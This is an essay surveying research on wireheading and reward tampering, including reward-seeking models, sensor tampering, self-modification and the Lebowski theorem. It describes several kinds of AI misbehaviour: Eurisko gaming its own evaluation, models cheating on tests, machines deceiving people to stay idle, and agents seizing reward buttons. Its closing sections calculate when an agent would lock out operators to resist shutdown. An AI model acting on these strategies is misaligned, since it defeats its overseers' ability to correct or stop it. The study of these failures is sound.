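The agent loses its reason to use the box when it connects its goal to its model. Hibbard specifies the goal in terms of "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent has to find something in its learned model that fits that description. It picks the switch, not the reading, so changing the reading does not increase its utility.

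Hibbard's agent knows that the two are distinct because it has experimented with the box. During training it can turn the box on for a step or two, change the reading and turn the box off again. The reading then returns to its earlier value. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so the shortest adequate model includes a switch that keeps its position while the agent isn't observing it. Cohen's agent runs a similar experiment, testing its camera with a piece of paper, but goes on to control the camera's view. The agents behave in opposite ways because Cohen's is trying to find out what produces its reward, while Hibbard's is trying to find out the state of the world.

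This agent also has no aversion to the box. It avoids using the box all the time only because it needs information. It has to see the switch once every four steps, just after chance has set it, and could leave the box on for the other three without losing or gaining anything. Hibbard notes the same limit in a world without chance, where an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep watching.

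In Hibbard's other example, three variables normally repeat a cycle of seven states, with a 1 percent chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent observes two of the variables and scores by correctly guessing the third, which it never sees. With the box on, it could guess from old observations for a while, but they would become less reliable at each step, so it leaves the box off. Hibbard proves this for an agent that has learned the right model. He argues less formally that the agent will very likely learn that model.

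He also acknowledges the main limitation, which is that he argues from examples and has no proof that any broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves.

### The proof about self-modification

An agent that avoids the box might still rewrite its utility function into one that favours the box. To rule this out, Hibbard considers an agent that at each step chooses both an action and the decision rule it will use from then on. The agent uses its present utility function to score the future it expects from each pair. Hibbard proves that this agent never needs to adopt a different rule.

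The proof is by contradiction. Suppose switching to some new rule were strictly better than keeping the current one. Then the new rule would have to do better after at least one possible observation. But the current rule already picks the best available pair of action and future rule after every observation, so no other rule can do better.

Hibbard assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, so its priorities don't shift merely because time passes. He also assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its rule only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its current rule if another is only as good.

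The assumption about the environment is the hardest to meet in practice, because a real machine runs on hardware that its owners, intruders and the machine itself can access. Hibbard accepts that an agent may make a mistake, or may be unable to stop other agents from corrupting its implementation. He also points out that the proof doesn't depend on a model-based utility function, so it would apply equally to an agent that values only its reward. Such an agent would preserve its goal and still use the delusion box.

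### How the goal can fail to match the model

The designer writes the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the goal has to be a description. Hibbard suggests that a description could include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. A goal might be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", with a name, an address and photographs to help the agent identify John Smith. The agent then has to find a structure in its model that fits the description. Hibbard assumes that methods for recognizing such structures exist and doesn't discuss how they would work.

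The difficulty of defining a model-based goal depends on what the designer knows about the environment in advance. For chess, a designer can program the whole model and define winning exactly. If nobody knows anything about the environment, a model-based goal is impossible. The physical world falls in between, and Hibbard expects designers to know enough about it to write usable descriptions.

But the search can fail, because the model may contain nothing that fits the description, or several things that do. Hibbard says the agent then either fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. He also accepts that the match may change as the agent learns. Yampolskiy lists a severe form of this as a danger. If new information forces an agent to reorganize its picture of the world, a goal written in the old terms may no longer apply to anything. He adds that a clever agent might reorganize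 its picture on purpose, to disable an inconvenient part of its goal. An agent that judges by its present goal would have no motive to do that, but it could still lose its goal by accident.

A mistaken match is worse than a missing one, because the agent carries on working. Suppose the painting robot's designers describe a blue panel with thousands of photographs. The robot's model may contain both the panels and the patches of colour that reach the lens, and the photographs fit either. If the robot matches the description to the patches, its goal is about its camera, and it will hold up the screen even though it knows the panels are bare. In the table above, this mistake would move the agent from the column about the switch to the column about the sensor reading, where the box is the better plan.

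In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) answered worries about inaccurate models by arguing that such models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. In his example, he mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer for false beliefs, since an agent that makes such mistakes will do badly at any goal. It is much less convincing when the agent has matched its goal to the wrong thing. The robot that has attached its goal to patches of colour may predict everything correctly, including what the panels will look like when it takes the screen away. Since none of its predictions fail, it has no reason from experience to correct the match.

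An agent can also have a goal about something real and still fulfil it in the wrong way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* discusses an agent that takes its values from people and corrupts those people's values. Hibbard proposes scoring outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that changing people's values does not raise the agent's score. This applies the argument from present goals to the people who supply the goal.

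### Yampolskiy's case that the problem remains unsolved

In his survey, Yampolskiy saw a consensus among researchers that machines able to predict the results of modifying themselves would choose not to wirehead. He disagreed and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for rational, self-improving optimizers above a certain level of ability.

The survey's two historical cases both come from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. Eurisko could change its own rules and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often found it idle in the morning. It had changed its rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. In the other case, one of its rules searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of each one's proposers, so it appeared to deserve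 credit for almost everything that went well. Lenat responded by moving the code that judged Eurisko's work to where Eurisko couldn't modify it. A defender of the view can fairly reply that Eurisko doesn't seem to have predicted how its changes would affect its discoveries, so it never met the conditions of the argument. But Eurisko does show that a program can be able to rewrite its goals well before it has the foresight to protect them.

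Yampolskiy's main objection is that Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, whereas a real agent would have to work it out, and no agent can predict the future of the whole universe. Even if a machine misjudged only one in 100 changes to its reward function, it would go astray as soon as somebody turned it on if it made trillions of these decisions per second.

The calculation treats every decision as a decision about self-modification, which is surely an exaggeration, but small risks do accumulate. If each change has an independent 1 percent chance of damaging the goal, the goal has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 changes and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500. If the risk is one in a million, it has better than a 99.9 percent chance of surviving 500. A defender could say that an agent that knows it makes mistakes will change itself rarely and carefully. Omohundro expected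 this, because a mistake that altered a system's goals would ruin its entire future as judged by its present goals. Gandhi can refuse an unlabelled pill without knowing what it does, but a self-improving machine can't always refuse, because it has to keep modifying itself to improve. An error that damages the goal also need not lead to lotus-eating, since it could equally leave the agent with some other goal about the world.

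Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent with a full understanding of its own design might conclude that its overall goal is to fulfil goals in general. It could then swap a hard goal for an easy one. This objection seems weak against the agents that Omohundro and Hibbard describe. A machine that ranks futures by the number of chess games it wins gives no credit for fulfilling goals in general. The objection would be stronger against a machine with no clearly defined goal.

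People are a test case, since some take drugs they know will ruin their lives. Yampolskiy's explanation is that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so those without a strong commitment are the most likely to wirehead. Hibbard used himself as an example of someone who refuses. He doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and his wife, and he values both now. The two accounts are compatible. Someone with firm goals and good foresight refuses the drug. But many addicts also care about their families and understand what the drug is doing to them, so knowing the consequences evidently isn't always enough for people, who only roughly resemble utility maximizers.

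Tomasik (2014) accepted that agents might naturally avoid wireheading, because they are either too limited to know how or clever enough to see that it would defeat their present goals. He called this argument speculative and thought people might prove it wrong by building AI systems with various utility functions and watching how the systems behaved.

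## The view that training does not produce agents that want reward

The arguments so far start from an agent's goal and work out what the agent would do, but Alex Turner asks where the goal comes from. Engineers train a modern learning system by rewarding some of its behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the system accordingly. They don't write a goal into it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, posted in July 2022, Turner argues that this process probably won't produce an agent that mainly wants reward. If he is right, Ring and Orseau may have described a reward maximizer correctly, but ordinary training is unlikely to make one. Turner himself believed the opposite during his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

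Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. AIXI is one, and he accepts that it would kill people and wirehead forever unless its reward was something like a constant. But AIXI maximizes reward by definition, and Turner knows of no real learning system that becomes more like AIXI as it grows more capable.

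### What happens in one training update

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient training without a world model. The policy is the network that turns observations into actions. It usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. The reward goes to the training algorithm, where it sets the size of the change made to the policy after an action:

change to the policy = step size × reward × (direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

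Suppose the painting robot is early in training and has three options, with the probabilities in the table below. It happens to paint a panel and earns a reward of 1. In the simplest algorithm of this kind, each option has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Assume a step size of 1, which is far larger than an engineer would use. The update then adds 0.50 (1 minus the probability of painting) to the score for painting, and subtracts each other option's probability from its score.

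| Option | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint a panel | 50% | +0.50 | 73% |
| Wait | 49% | −0.49 | 26% |
| Hold up the blue screen | 1% | −0.01 | 0.9% |

Holding up the screen would have earned more reward than painting one panel, but the robot didn't try it, so the update didn't reflect the higher reward. The update even made that action slightly less likely.

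Turner applies the same reasoning to the thoughts behind an action. His example is someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "The pizza shop is nearby". Those thoughts were about pizza and friends, so the person comes to want pizza and friends more. If the person had instead been thinking about how pizza activates their reward circuitry, that thought would have been strengthened, making them a little more likely to want reward for itself. Turner accepts that this is a path to wireheading, but he sees no more reason to expect an agent to start on it than to expect a robot trained in a blue room to care about blue walls.

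The original post stated that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. The post now claims only that training makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Most of the argument still holds, but it is harder to predict which thoughts a trained system will end up with.

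### Why a trained system might leave the button alone

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds pleasant, with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a cognition-updater button each time it succeeds. The robot eventually understands what the button does, considers pressing it, and predicts that doing so would make it more likely to press the button again. Training has given the robot thoughts about rubbish, and none of them gives it a reason to want to become more likely to press the button.

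The robot also has a reason not to press the button. If it came to care about the button, it would stop clearing rubbish, and it currently wants the rubbish cleared. This is Gandhi's argument about the pill, applied to a goal that came from training instead of a designer. Turner expects a system to acquire a goal of this kind, based on something that accompanied reward in the past, before it could come to want reward. The system would then protect that goal from change.

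This avoids Hibbard's problem of describing a goal in advance, but it also means nobody has chosen the goal. Blue panels and blue camera images both accompanied the painting robot's rewards. If training left the robot wanting blue images rather than reward, it would still hold up the screen. Turner's argument therefore counts against reward tampering much more than against sensor tampering.

A robot might also seize the button without wanting reward. Turner quotes Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change its values. From the outside, this could look much like wireheading.

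### Whether selecting for reward selects for wanting it

Turner argues that changing a system through training until it gets a lot of reward doesn't guarantee that it will want reward. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people generally don't want to spread their genes. They want food, friends and children.

His more direct answer is that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training equally favours robots that seek reward, robots that seek the object and robots that seek red things.

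This depends on the reward being accurate. Suppose a system trains on 100 programming tasks, and faulty tests reject the correct answer in 10 of them. A system that aims to write correct programs passes 90, while one that works out what each test will accept passes all 100, so training favours the second. Real rewards contain many such errors, and a system that understands how people or tests will score its work can exploit each of them. Turner could reply that training might only add a trick for faulty tests to a system that otherwise wants to write good programs. That is possible, but adding a separate trick for every sort of error becomes more complicated than aiming to score well, which covers them all.

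Turner recognizes a version of this problem. If a system learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, training strengthens its thoughts about each task only during that task. Thoughts about reward could help with both, and so grow stronger throughout training. He answers that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. The examples don't show which effect is larger.

Another reply is that researchers who design learning algorithms may be moving towards methods that produce reward maximizers, even if today's methods rarely do. They want high scores on many kinds of task, and they abandon methods that leave too much reward uncollected. But they also want the reward earned in the intended way. When they see a robot holding up a screen, they treat it as a fault and fix it. Their efforts therefore favour systems that collect reward without being caught tampering, and a system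 might do that because it wants reward or because it wants to do the job.

### When the system stumbles on the shortcut

Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the best policy for a given reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead there. Turner points out that such an algorithm would make you travel across the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. People don't behave like this, because they don't try everything. A robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that these proofs don't apply to real agents.

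He seems too confident here. A simulated robot can drive off a cliff a million times with little harm, and a system that writes software can try almost anything in a test environment. With that many attempts, rare actions turn up. If a system has a 1 percent chance of trying the shortcut on each attempt, it has a 63 percent chance of trying it at least once in 100 attempts. The chance is also 63 percent over a million attempts if the chance on each is one in a million.

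In the example above, suppose the robot does try the screen and gets a reward of 5. The same formula raises the probability of choosing the screen from 1 percent to 94 percent in one update. Practical algorithms change probabilities more slowly. Alex Mallen notes in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that a common safeguard usually stops a probability from changing by more than about 20 percent of its current value per step. At that rate, the probability would still pass 50 percent after 22 rewarded updates.

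Turner's answer is to keep the button away from the system until the system can predict how pressing it would affect it. This is sensible advice for a physical button, but it is harder to follow when the system, the tests and the program that issues the score all run on the same computers, and a designer may not know every route to the score. A robot that learns a shortcut this way need not want reward, since it may only have a strong habit of holding up screens. Training could therefore produce lotus-eating even if Turner is right about what trained systems want.

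### A learner that wants the button pressed

Steven Byrnes studies what he calls brain-like AGI, a future general AI that would learn roughly as the brain does. It would have a world model to predict events and a value function to estimate how good a situation or plan is. Programmers would write a separate reward function. Whenever a reward arrived, the value function's estimates would shift toward it. The system would choose plans that its value function rated highly.

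In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes imagines that the programmers connect the reward function to a button on a wall. He expects the machine to want somebody to press the button once it has experienced a few presses, but not if it has only been told about the button. For example, each press might bring a reward of 10 and move the value function halfway towards that reward. The value of seeing the button pressed would then rise from 0 to 5 after one press, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three, which is enough to influence every later plan.

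Some readers object that training usually takes vast numbers of repetitions. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, needed millions of rewards, for example. Byrnes answers that one delicious meal at a restaurant is enough to make someone want to return, and that they can then use their general knowledge of the world to book a table and work out which bus to take during road construction.

He sets several other conditions. The machine should already understand the world well, and it should be able to see each press, perhaps through a video feed, so that it connects the press with the reward. The reward from the button has to outweigh rewards from other sources, such as a drive to satisfy curiosity. The operators should have a record of pressing the button when they promised to, or the machine will have no reason to work for them.

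Byrnes's machine could have the same history as Turner's rubbish robot, with a person pressing a button in plain view after each success. Turner predicts that the robot will care about rubbish, whereas Byrnes predicts that the machine will care about the button. Turner has in mind a policy-gradient update, which makes the robot's own actions more likely, and the robot didn't press the button. Byrnes has in mind a value function, which rates situations, and just before every reward a person's hand was on the button. Turner expects his main lessons to carry over to learners with a world model, but he also expects the set-up to make a large difference to what they value.

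The result also depends on what the machine can see. Byrnes expects that if the operators hid the button and paused the machine while they scored each email it sent, sending a good email would come to feel satisfying in itself, like swallowing food when hungry. He still thinks this would be a bad plan, and he calls reward buttons a terrible plan because a machine that could seize its button would do so.

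In the terms used here, Byrnes's machine has a world-based goal, since it wants a button pressed. But this goal wouldn't restrain it much, because the part of the world it cares about is its own reward mechanism. If it started to want other red buttons pressed, it would press them, get no reward and lose interest. Because it learns constantly, its desires would keep shifting back towards whatever delivers reward.

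*Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong essay that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes the state an agent is trying to bring about from the measure that shapes what it tries to bring about. If training ends before deployment, reward stops shaping the system's aims. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, pursues its aims while reward is still shaping them. Turner's argument is therefore most secure for systems whose training has ended.

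### Why people who know about drugs often decline them

Turner and Byrnes give much the same explanation of why most people don't take addictive drugs. Learning that a drug exists doesn't create a craving for it. Like Hibbard with methamphetamine, someone who has never tried a drug judges the idea of taking it by what they already value, such as their work or their dog. By avoiding the drug, they also avoid the experience that would change their judgment.

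Tomasik shows how this works for someone who does care about pleasure. He writes a parent's utility as

utility = 1 × my happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness

and considers a machine that could make the parent believe that the whole family was perfectly happy. Suppose everyone's happiness is 6 out of 10, for a total of 12. The machine would raise the parent's happiness to 10, but if the children's happiness fell to 1 each without their parent, the total would be 11. The parent refuses, even though they would be delighted once inside. If the children's happiness fell only to 3, the total would be 13, and the parent would accept. So other values protect an agent only if they are strong enough and the shortcut would do enough damage to them.

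Addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, and a commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that a machine might similarly try to remove its desire for the button. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because the drug competes with their other drives. Programmers who wanted a machine to care only about the button would first switch off its other drives, so it would have no competing reason to remove that desire.

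Humans may also be a misleading example. Tomasik observed that if a drug is common in a species' environment, evolution will eventually favour animals that don't find it very rewarding. People have been through a long process of this kind, unlike a newly built AI, though Tomasik wasn't sure how much of our resistance to wireheading comes from selection. People also can't change their beliefs by willpower, whereas a program might be able to edit its own directly.

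He added that simple learners can wirehead by accident. A light-seeking robot might press itself against a bulb forever without detecting that anything was wrong. Turner's own evidence is mixed as well. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over a pizza that gave them no pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He therefore expects trained agents to care about reward somewhat, but not mainly.

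### The debate over reward-seeking models

Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effects of training a language model with rewards. This has become the usual way to build advanced systems, and it weakens one of his arguments. His rubbish robot has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model has already learned about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, from text before reward training begins. Turner has since accepted this point. He now considers systems that pursue reward for its own sake more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them unless somebody sets out to make one.

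He also distinguishes a system that pursues the reward signal from one that finds an unintended way to pass a test, and regards the cheating seen in recent models as almost entirely the second kind. His 2022 definition doesn't separate the two very clearly. A model that copies the expected answers into its program gets reward without finishing the task, and if it did so reliably, it would seem to count as a reward optimizer.

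In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objected to the term "reward hacking" for the lying and cheating of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. The examples people were sharing came from ordinary use, where there was no reward. The model might have learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded during training, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether that had happened.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, takes reward-seeking more seriously. Mallen's essay treats it as a form of fitness-seeking, a group of motives that aim at whatever leads training or developers to preserve a model's behaviour. A model might want a high reward for its current task, or it might want developers to deploy it, even if that means getting less reward. Mallen thinks training could favour such motives because a single simple aim works in every task. They also need less reasoning than scheming, in which a model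 performs well only to gain influence for some longer-term purpose. That extra reasoning may disappear if training never uses it.

Mallen considers this outcome far from certain. Training might instead produce what he calls a kludge, a collection of narrower drives that together earn high reward. He also counts a model as reward-seeking if it wants something very close to reward, such as "performing well according to the training criteria". Turner's reward optimizer is a narrower category, so some of their disagreement is about definitions. A model that wants to pass its tests but doesn't care about the resulting reward could be evidence for both views.

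Mallen also offers a possible answer to Byrnes's puzzle of why models cheat where there is no reward. A reward-seeker might act as if it were still in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't, because a model that stopped doing so whenever it thought training was over would sometimes be wrong and lose reward.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) goes further, claiming that current models' misbehaviour "increasingly resembles" fitness-seeking, though it is still somewhat incoherent. The essay considers fitness-seekers notably safer than schemers in many ways. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) suggests that developers might be able to satisfy a model's desire for reward with few resources, giving it less reason to act against them.

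### Telling a desire for reward from a rewarded habit

Watching a system do well on familiar tasks won't reveal whether it wants reward, as with the two versions of the painting robot. Its written reasoning helps only a little. A system that writes about getting a higher reward may want reward, or may be using the word loosely, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

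Researchers could test whether a system wants reward or only has rewarded habits by putting it in a new situation, where its old behaviour no longer earns reward and some action that training never rewarded does. A system that wants reward should switch as soon as it understands the change, before it has received any reward for switching. If it only has rewarded habits, it should carry on as before until further training changes it.

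Suppose someone convinces the painting robot that the counting program now counts bare panels instead of blue ones, or offers it the maximum score for doing nothing.

| What drives the robot | The score now counts bare panels | It can have the maximum score for no work |
|---|---|---|
| A desire for reward | Leaves the panels bare | Takes the offer |
| A desire for blue panels | Keeps painting | Keeps painting |
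| A habit of painting | Keeps painting | Keeps painting |

Somebody could distinguish the last two by taking away the brush. A robot that wants blue panels should look for another way to colour them, while one with only a habit may keep making the same movements without the brush.

The first test is awkward to run on a language model, because the model may take the announcement as an instruction and obey it. Redwood Research proposes a version of the second test, called an honest test. Developers give a model real control over its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward on the present task should do so, even if it knows developers will then refuse to use it. A model that wants to stay in use should decline and keep working, so declining doesn't rule out every kind of fitness-seeker.

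The model also has to believe the offer. It may suspect that developers will interrupt it and train it not to accept, in which case refusing could be the best way to get reward. Developers could build a reputation for keeping such promises. But if they train a model against the results of honest tests, it may learn not to believe them.

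## Whether a machine that controls its own inputs is harmless

Suppose someone does build a machine that wants high reward, and it takes control of its reward signal. Some people find this reassuring because they expect the machine to drop any large, dangerous project it might otherwise have pursued and sit idle with a perfect score. Critics answer that the machine could lose that score, and that the people who can switch it off are the most likely to take it away.

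### The Lebowski theorem

The reassuring view is called the Lebowski theorem, a joking reference to the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach gave it that name in 2018, when he tweeted that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Jason Kottke's blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents the tweet as a reply to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In Kottke's reading, such a machine would predict how much work the task required and alter itself so that making paperclips was no longer its goal.

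The post also quotes Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, which anticipated the idea. In the novel, a dim computer does whatever people tell it, but a clever one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or get out of it. Some computers pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone. This is less reassuring than the theorem, because a computer that deceives people for that purpose is already defending its idleness.

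*The Lebowski Theorem*, a LessWrong post that tries to state the case charitably, turns the tweet into an argument. Its example is an AI that uses cameras to count smiles and tries to maximize the count. Yudkowsky had warned that such a machine might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. A defender of the theorem replies that the machine has easier options. It could send itself pictures of smiles through the cameras, raise the counter in its memory, or edit its utility function to return the largest number the computer can store. All of these are faster than rebuilding the solar system and less likely to go wrong. The defender says the same of every plan that would kill everyone as a side effect, because the machine could fake success sooner and more reliably, and concludes that the most likely failure is an idle machine.

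Lotus-eating makes a machine harmless only if the machine can fake success more easily than it can achieve its goal. The machine must also optimize for the score itself, and have nothing left to do once the score is perfect.

Faking success isn't always easier than achieving it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that a player could in theory win a game of Go by hacking the computer it runs on, but that this can be very different from anything a normal Go program does. A program that has only ever placed stones on a board may never discover how to do it.

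### Whether the critics want it both ways

Omohundro's chess machine is the usual counterexample to the assumption that a machine's goal is its score. Its goal is to win games, and a false count of wins doesn't help it do that. One reply from the defender in *The Lebowski Theorem* is that if designers give a machine a function for deciding who won, and a counter, they have no grounds to expect it to pursue what they meant by winning instead. This is a fair point about a machine whose goal is to raise the counter, but it doesn't show that every machine would have that goal.

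The other reply is that critics are inconsistent. They say it is extremely hard to specify a goal well enough to make a machine safe, yet they assume that somebody has specified "win games of chess" so well that the machine recognizes and rejects every way of cheating. Designers who can do that should also be able to tell the machine to avoid catastrophes and to ask when it isn't sure. If designers can't specify the goal that well, cheating is at least as likely as catastrophe.

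The post replies on the critics' behalf that designers have many chances to get a safeguard wrong, and that any one mistake could be catastrophic. For example, designers who had to get 200 things right, with a 99 percent chance on each, would have only a 13 percent chance of getting them all right. This argument explains why safety is hard, but not why the mistakes wouldn't mostly lead to cheating.

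A comment under the post suggests a better answer. The commenter doesn't expect the machine to robustly understand its intended goal. It might instead pursue something loosely correlated with its reward, and fill the universe with boards piled high with microscopic chess pieces. A false count wouldn't serve that goal, even though nobody specified the goal successfully. Any goal about something other than the counter is enough for a machine to reject the counter, but safety requires a goal about the right thing, which is much harder to achieve. This answers the charge that the critics call the same task both easy and hard. The charge still counts against anyone who is sure that a badly specified goal will be about the outside world, because training or a mistaken match could equally leave the machine with a goal about its camera image.

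Another commenter proposed that a machine might refuse to cheat openly but take the easiest shortcut it could justify to itself. For example, a paperclip maximizer might conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop. A third commenter objected that a machine would need a kind of doublethink to hack its reward without noticing. That objection seems right about reward hacking, but the paperclip maximizer doesn't need to deceive itself. If the total is already infinite, making another paperclip doesn't increase it, so a machine can have a goal about the world and still end up idle.

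### Hackable reward as a safety valve

The opening post of the online discussion where the blue-maximizing robot appeared gave a more practical version of the theorem. It argued that a hackable reward acts as a "mild safety valve". Training makes a system more intelligent gradually, so the system may learn to hack its reward before it is clever enough to do much harm. After that, greater intelligence would bring it no more reward.

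A machine that controls its own inputs could plausibly stop improving, because once everything it does earns the maximum reward, training no longer reinforces any behaviour over another.

From this, the poster concluded that moderate progress in safety might be more dangerous than very little, but called the conclusion speculative. Researchers who make AI systems less able to tamper with reward could remove what would otherwise stop a system from improving before it reaches human level. The system would then face safeguards built by people less capable than itself. People can easily build safeguards they can't break themselves, but, as in cryptography, it is very hard to build ones that nobody else can break. The poster was fairly confident that an unsafe AI would tamper with its reward before trying anything more ambitious.

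Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, replied that developers want machines that do something besides hack their rewards. When a system starts hacking, they will secure whatever channel it used, which would close the valve even if safety researchers refuse to help. The poster answered that the effect should still influence which safety work people put first, since work on safer self-driving cars, for example, could do harm if done poorly.

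Redwood Research's recent *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes creating something like the valve on purpose. Flawed training might give models bad motives of some kind, so it suggests that developers choose the kind in advance, so that a model that learns to hack rewards is most likely to develop a harmless form of reward-seeking instead of a long-term desire for power. The name refers to the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. The proposal requires developers to shape the model's motives, whereas the original safety valve depends on a machine happening to stop at a convenient point.

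### What a machine with a perfect score can lose

Dai mainly objected to the idea that the machine would stop. Once it had hacked its reward, it would probably try to protect itself and its signal from people trying to shut it down. He thought the only sure way to do this was to take over the universe and leave no other agents in it except ones on its side. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* compared two machines. One just hacks its reward, and people turn it off within a few days. The other first builds a second AI to maximize its reward for it, and can then keep a perfect score until the sun burns out.

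Ring and Orseau had reached a similar conclusion more formally. After showing that a reward maximizer would use the delusion box, they made their agents mortal by moving each agent's code into the environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. The agent can also rewrite itself, so each action now consists of a program for the box, an ordinary action, and the code the agent proposes to run next.

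For comparison, they define a survival agent. It scores 1 at every step when its code is the same as at the start, and 0 at every other step. Their Statement 6 is that a reward maximizer with a delusion box behaves exactly like this survival agent, under the following conditions:

- The agent's code can take only two forms, the original and a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action, proposes to remain a simpleton, and makes the box deliver a reward of 0.
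- The agent can overwrite its reward and still receive everything the world sends, including the true reward, in the rest of its observation.
- The agent is the optimal version, which doesn't have to learn because it already knows exactly how its environment works.
- The reward maximizer and the survival agent look equally far ahead, and each gives equal weight to every step up to that limit.

The argument then takes four steps:

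1. While its code is intact, the agent can program the box to deliver a reward of 1. It loses no information by doing so, and an agent that accepted less would not be optimal. Intact code therefore means a reward of 1.
2. If the code is not intact, the agent has become the simpleton, and its reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly those steps when the code is intact, which is how the survival agent keeps score.
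4. The two agents give every possible future the same total, so they choose the same actions.

For example, if the code stays intact for 700 of the next 1,000 steps, that future is worth 700 to both agents. Neither gives any weight to the task the designers intended.

The result depends heavily on the simpleton's reward of 0. If replacing the agent instead left the box delivering 1, the reward would be the same whether or not the original code survived, and the agent would have no reason to protect that code. The agent's reason to protect its code therefore depends on whether it expects the reward to continue without it. Switching off most machines would presumably end their reward, so their position would be like the one Ring and Orseau describe.

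Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn about its environment to end up behaving like the agent in the special case. But their Statement 5 shows that learning can make a survival agent timid. In their example, one action is harmless and another deletes the agent's code for a single step before restoring it. Once the agent thinks it is probably in such a world, it never tries the second action again. If that action is opening a door, the agent stays in the room for good. However, an agent that understands its surroundings can plan better to avoid danger, so it has some reason to explore where this seems safe.

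A survival agent also need not be violent. Ring and Orseau say the goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state in which to use the box, and could reach one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. These methods would affect people very differently, and we can't tell from Statement 6 which one the agent would choose. The prediction-seeking agent has to watch the world to stay alive, but watching exposes it to events it may fail to predict.

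### How far ahead the machine plans

Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer counts rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything later. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a machine has seized its signal and receives a reward of 1 at each step. If it sits idle, there is a 1 percent chance at every step that its operators will switch it off before the next reward arrives. It could instead give up one step's reward to try to lock them out. The attempt has a 50 percent chance of making it completely safe. If the attempt fails, the operators switch it off at once. For a machine that looks m steps ahead, the expected rewards are

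sit idle: 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^m = 99 × (1 − 0.99^m)

lock the operators out: 0.5 × (m − 1)

| Steps the machine looks ahead | Sit idle | Lock the operators out | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | Sit idle |
| 100 | 62.8 | 49.5 | Sit idle |
| 1,000 | 99.0 | 499.5 | Lock the operators out |

A machine that looks only one step ahead gains nothing from a fight, because all the benefits come after that step. For a machine that looks 1,000 steps ahead, sitting idle is worth only 99, because the operators will almost certainly have switched it off by the end. It should attack even if its chance of success is only about 10 percent. With a 50 percent chance of success, attacking becomes the better plan once the machine looks 159 steps ahead. Even 1,000 steps may be a short time, since at one step per second they take less than 17 minutes.

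Planning only a short way ahead makes a machine less ambitious, but the machine may still tamper with its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* describes an AI that works inside a sealed room and plans only to the end of its current session. The post originally called this design "benign", but Dai objected that such a machine would still manipulate its operator's mind, if it could, to get the maximum reward before the session ended.

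The table also relies on the assumption that the machine's goal is to make its reward last. A machine whose goal was only to reach the maximum once would have nothing to protect afterwards. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is similar because it can reach its goal only once, so it needs to be safe only until then.

Limiting the size of the reward doesn't have the same effect. *Why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards* considers a superintelligence whose owners threaten to punish it for taking over its reward. If rewards have no upper limit, the machine can ignore the threat, because it could turn the universe into a giant computer and give itself a reward far larger than any punishment. A machine that values only rewards of 0 or 1 would gain nothing from such a large number. But the rewards in the table never exceed 1 either, and the machine that looks 1,000 steps ahead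 still attacks. A limit on each reward doesn't limit how many rewards the machine can collect or how certain it tries to make them.

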